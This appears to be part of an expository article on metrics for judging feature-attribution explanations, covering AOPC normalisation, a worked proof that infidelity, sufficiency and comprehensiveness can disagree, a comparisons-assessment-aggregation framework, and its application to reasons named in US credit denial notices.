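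Averaging over tasks can create another scale problem. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with Llama, 0.919 over five datasets. But scores on one dataset, BoolQ, ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while scores on the other four stayed below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth of nine, behind value zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT.

Scores from different networks need a common scale too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two points of comparison for perturbation tests, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. An evaluator could use them to normalise AOPC:

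normalised AOPC = (AOPC − AOPC_random) / (AOPC_best − AOPC_random)

Suppose a map scores 0.60 on network A, where a random order scores 0.40 and the best order 0.80. Another map scores 0.25 on network B, where a random order scores 0.10 and the best order 0.30. The map for A has the higher raw score, but the map for B has the higher normalised score, 0.75 against 0.50. Normalising never changes the ranking of maps for the same image and network, because it uses the same two constants for every map. It can change the ranking when scores are averaged over many images, because each image has its own scale.

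Both constants are hard to estimate. A search can't try every order of 784 pixels, and if it misses the best one, the normalised scores come out too high. The random order is a biased zero point because it scatters its pixels, and according to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), isolated pixels add to the fall in a pixel-flipping curve.

### Three explanations, three winners

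Metrics can conflict even without noise or differences in scale. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness using a model with four binary features. The model's score is 20 for the input 1111. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

An attribution of (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts these drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero if the perturbations remove one feature at a time. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has errors of 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5, which is far worse.

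Sufficiency, with two features kept, reverses the order. The first attribution keeps features 1 and 2, which score only 1 on their own, a loss of 19. The other keeps features 2 and 3, which score 7, a loss of 13. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are present, but contributes little when only feature 2 is. A third attribution completes the proof:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
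|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score, and its scores could be probabilities if they were all divided by 20. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

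### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues break a metric into three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator sets against the original. The assessment is a rule for judging the model's response to each, and the aggregation combines the judgements into one number:

Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for the predicted class. The distribution ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, with signs arranged so that higher is always better:

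| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Minus the squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size replaced | Drop in score, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen features removed | Drop in score | Mean |
| AOPC | Top-ranked sets of several sizes replaced | Drop in score | Mean |
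| PGI | Noise in top-ranked sets | Absolute change in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only chosen features kept | Minus the drop in score | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked sets restored | Score | Mean |
| PGU | Noise outside top-ranked sets | Minus the absolute change in score | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. Retraining tests such as ROAR don't fit the scheme, because they change the model as well as the input.

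According to Shanklin and colleagues, the metrics differ because an attribution can be interpreted in several ways. A user can take the same numbers as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a set of features. Each interpretation has to be accurate about the model, but each needs a different test. Shanklin and colleagues therefore see most disagreement between metrics as a difference in what the evaluator wants to know, rather than as error in measuring one agreed quantity.

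They support this by noting that their scheme reproduces each metric's rankings exactly. That argument is weaker than the one about claims, because two measures can each be exactly defined and still be imperfect indicators of the same thing, as mercury and electronic thermometers are of temperature.

### Fitting in the smallest change

Robustness-S isn't among the eight metrics. The following reconstruction of Robustness-S̄_r, for a model with two classes, is not from their paper:

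- The comparisons are all possible changes to the features in S̄_r, with S_r fixed.
- The assessment of a change is its size if it flips the decision and infinity if it doesn't.
- The aggregation is the infimum, the largest number that no assessment falls below.

The earlier model keeps its decision while 4x₁ + 3x₂ is positive. Suppose the sum is currently 6 and an attribution marks x₁. Lowering x₂ by 1 leaves the sum at 3, so the decision holds and the assessment is infinity. Lowering x₂ by 3 flips the decision, so the assessment is 3. Lowering it by 2.1 also flips the decision, and the assessment is 2.1. The infimum over all changes to x₂ is 2, which is Robustness-S̄_r.

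Shanklin and colleagues set conditions that keep the three parts separate. The assessment may use only the model's scores at the original and altered inputs. With two classes, those scores are enough to tell whether the decision flipped, because it flips when the probability of the original class falls below ½. With three classes, a probability of 0.4 may or may not be the highest, so the score alone doesn't show whether the decision flipped.

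The aggregation must depend only on the distribution of the assessments. We can meet this condition by drawing the changes from Gaussian noise on S̄_r, which can produce a change of any size in any direction, and by having the infimum ignore flips that have zero probability. Ignoring those flips doesn't alter the result if the model's score is continuous, because every input with a probability below ½ is surrounded by others that are also below ½.

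In this form, Robustness-S̄_r closely resembles PGU. For a given set of features, both can use the same noise for comparison, and they differ only in how they assess and aggregate the results.

The PGD search is better seen as a way of estimating the infimum. It is not one of the three parts, because it uses the model to choose which changes to try, and the conditions forbid that for comparisons. A better search can improve the estimate, but it can't show whether an evaluator should care about the worst case or the average.

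### What a credit notice should name

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to the notices US creditors send when they refuse a loan. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor considered, but doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. Nair and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a method based on Shapley values. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

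The setting helps narrow the choice of reference. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and where the application fell short. One of the official example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both considerations favour a reference just inside the approval boundary. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

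The setting gives less guidance when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting utilisation alone would remove the whole 4, but if the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

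Extending the example shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness also disagree about the notice. The applicant is 9.5 above the reference in total.

| Reasons named | Drop if the applicant corrects both | Increase these two produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Utilisation and short history | 4.0 | 4.0 |

On a comprehensiveness test, which uses the middle column, utilisation and delinquency score best. On a sufficiency test, which uses the last column, delinquency and inquiries score best, and the Shapley method selects the same pair. If the lender refuses anyone more than 3 above the reference, an applicant who corrects delinquency and inquiries is still at 4 and is refused. Correcting utilisation and delinquency brings the score to 2.5, and the lender approves the loan.

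Comprehensiveness is therefore the better guide in this case for someone who wants to qualify next time. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in general, because redundant factors get no credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using the Shapley ranking but doesn't determine which rule should replace it.

### Purpose or validation

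Shanklin and colleagues want the metric to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used. Hedström and colleagues want existing metrics to be better validated, and they compare pixel flipping with faithfulness correlation as two estimators of the same quality. The credit example favours Shanklin and colleagues. Its scores contain no noise, so both tests would pass any reliability check and still lead to different notices.

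A metric that suits the purpose still needs to be validated. A lender might have good reasons to want attributions that track changes in the model's score, but a faithfulness correlation whose rankings change under tiny amounts of noise would be useless for checking them. Choosing metrics by purpose also leaves room for abuse, since a company could look at several metric scores and then choose a purpose that suits the best one. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for studies that report attributions. A similar list for metrics, completed before anyone computes the scores, would make such choices harder to hide.

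Planted features come closest to settling the choice by experiment, but they leave part of it open. If a network reacts to a watermark in either of two corners and an image has both, a map that marks only one corner shows a watermark that is sufficient for the reaction but not necessary, since the other would also trigger it. The evaluator knows exactly how the network works, but still has to decide whether the map should mark sufficient inputs or necessary ones.
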